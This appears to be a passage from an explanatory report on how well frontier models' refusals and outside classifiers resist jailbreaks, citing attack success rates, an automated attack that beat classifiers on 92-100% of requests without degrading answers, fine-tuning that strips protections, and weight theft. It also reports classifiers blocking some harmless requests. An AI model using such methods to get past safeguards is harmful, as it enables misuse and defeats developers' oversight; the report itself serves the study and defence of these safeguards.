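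The results by subject make this more plausible. On computer security, the two attacks together succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. The classifiers specifically cover computer security, so the fall may not be due to safety training. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from these numbers how the model would have behaved without them. The replies may also not all come from one model. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that a broad range of biology questions to Fable 5 get passed to Opus 4.8.

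Filters can completely hide a model's underlying behaviour from testers who see only the finished product. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. OpenAI provided several versions built on the same saved set of weights but with different safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the biology classifiers switched off rarely refused a set of requests about evading screening, while every version with full production safeguards refused them every time.

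SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Earlier models had also refused such requests without classifiers, so the version SecureBio first tested was another case of a newer model losing some protection. SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13. In that time the model went from refusing almost no requests to refusing all of them, which looks like a change in its willingness to help rather than in what it knows.

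### Why developers add safeguards outside the model

If a jailbroken model performs almost as well as an ordinary one, any jailbreak that gets past its refusals could be serious, so developers have good reason not to rely on refusals alone. OpenAI describes several other safeguards around Astra. Classifiers check requests and answers, and some read the model's internal activations. Other systems look for patterns across a user's conversations. The company also investigates suspected abuse, can act against the accounts involved, and restricts the most advanced security work to approved users. Google seems to be taking a similar approach. *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)*, a post by the AI security vendor Future AGI, says that Gemini 4 Argon adds real-time screening to the refusals the model learned in safety training.

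An outside classifier has some advantages over a refusal. It can screen an exchange without being asked to help, so an instruction aimed at the main model may not affect it. A developer can also update it without risking damage to the main model's other skills. Zhu and colleagues tested their 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, using 25 harmful biology requests. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got through. Some complicated codes got through on 52% to 92% of requests, but they reduced the model's performance by about a third. The classifiers therefore forced attackers to accept worse answers, which refusal training had not done.

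One automated attack avoided this trade-off, because making it better at evading the classifier did not make the model's answers worse. It got past the classifiers on 92% to 100% of requests to the three protected models and reduced each model's performance by less than 5%. Classifiers are therefore a second obstacle, but they have their own weaknesses, which an attacker with enough resources can also search for.

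Classifiers also block legitimate work. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that it chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at computer security, and that its classifiers will still block some harmless requests. They produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but more than Opus 5's. Monitoring also reduces privacy, since customers have to let Anthropic keep their Fable data for 30 days.

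### Hosted services and released weights

On a hosted service, the company runs the model on its own computers and sees every request. Suppressing a harmful capability can be quite effective there, because the company controls how often anyone can try to elicit it. A jailbreak that works once in 500 attempts is of little use to someone whose account closes after 20 suspicious ones. Attackers can open many accounts, so companies also try to identify accounts run by the same person and limit who can open them. Account limits don't prevent an attacker from practising on another model first.

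A company can also repair a hosted model after someone finds a jailbreak, as OpenAI did with the Atlas agent. The repair helps more if the company notices the jailbreak quickly and if a single successful answer can do little harm. Suppression is therefore more useful against fraud, where a criminal needs help repeatedly, than against a weapon for which one good set of instructions might be enough.

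Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try jailbreaks as often as they like, with no filter and no account to lose. They can also fine-tune the model instead of jailbreaking it. Hossain and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning removed almost all the protection that adversarial training had given Llama-3-8B, and nobody can recall the copies once the weights are released. Franco's study used open-weight Qwen models with their refusals removed to write its attacks, because models that still refused would not have written them. In open-weight models, keeping hazardous text out of pretraining has withstood far more retraining than refusals have, though only for some kinds of knowledge.

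The difference between the two kinds of release disappears if someone steals a hosted model's weights. A thief would get Astra's abilities without the classifiers, account checks or monitoring, and could train away the refusals. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts internal access to them. A developer that relies on suppression has to treat this security as part of its defence against misuse. Selling fine-tuning as a service creates a similar but smaller risk, because customers can change the weights without having a copy of them.

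### What a safety case can claim from refusal rates

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Refusal rates belong in the part about safeguards, not the part about what the model can do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its danger levels by what models could do "without additional mitigations", so adding a safeguard later does not lower the level a model has reached. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also covers capabilities and safeguards under separate headings.

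For a hosted model, the chance that one attempt produces harmful help is roughly

$$P(\text{model complies})\times P(\text{filters miss it}\mid\text{model complies})$$

Astra complied with 8.5% of the jailbreaks in OpenAI's computer-security test. If its filters missed 1% of the harmful answers (an invented figure), 0.085% of attempts would succeed. But the filters' miss rate has to be measured on jailbreaks that have already beaten the model. If those jailbreaks also got past the filters half the time, 4.25% of attempts would succeed, which is 50 times as many. A developer who tests the model and the filters separately and multiplies the results assumes that they fail independently. Zhu and colleagues' study gives a reason to doubt this, because it includes an attack that beat the classifiers without making the answers worse.

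Some developers might want to add a third factor for the poor quality of jailbroken answers. Zhu and colleagues advise against this for the most capable models unless someone has measured the loss in quality for the particular model, jailbreak and task. The average loss for Opus 4.6 would give a factor of about 0.92, which hardly changes the result.

Even if none of 1,000 test attempts succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 successes in a million attempts, at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes that the test attempts resemble those of real attackers, who look for whatever the tests left out. Developers can fairly claim in a safety case that a named version of a model, with named safeguards, resisted certain attackers for a certain amount of time. They need new evidence for each release, given what happened with Fable 5.1 and the early version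 of GPT-6.2 Astra.

A claim of "no jailbreaks" in a safety case would be hard to check without a definition of the term. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, while Franco counted 1,282 harmful answers from the same model. Both can be true, because Anthropic's statement covers only the most serious kind of jailbreak, and Franco's count includes insults, violent stories and advice on manipulating people. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that when a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

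### What outsiders cannot find out

Companies publish far more about how their models perform than about how they train them. Anthropic disclosed neither the training data nor the methods behind Fable 5. OpenAI says Astra's resistance comes from new training techniques for robustness, which could be CAT, LAT or something quite different. Without knowing the method, outsiders can't tell which of the laboratory results in the earlier sections apply to these models.

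Outsiders cannot compare a commercial model with a copy that differs only in its adversarial training. A company may change the pretraining data, model size, safety training and filters all at once between releases. If a new model fails to answer a dangerous question, it might be refusing, it might never have learned the answer because the developer filtered the training data, or a classifier might have blocked the exchange.

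Government testers can separate some of these causes. OpenAI says it gave the UK AI Security Institute "helpful-only" models, with certain guardrails removed, and switched off individual safeguards so that the testers could probe the others. Testers can use a helpful-only model to show that the developer's training produced a dangerous ability, but not to learn what adversarial training then did to that ability, because the model lacks some of the safety training. To learn that, they would have to retrain the production weights and see how quickly the ability came back.
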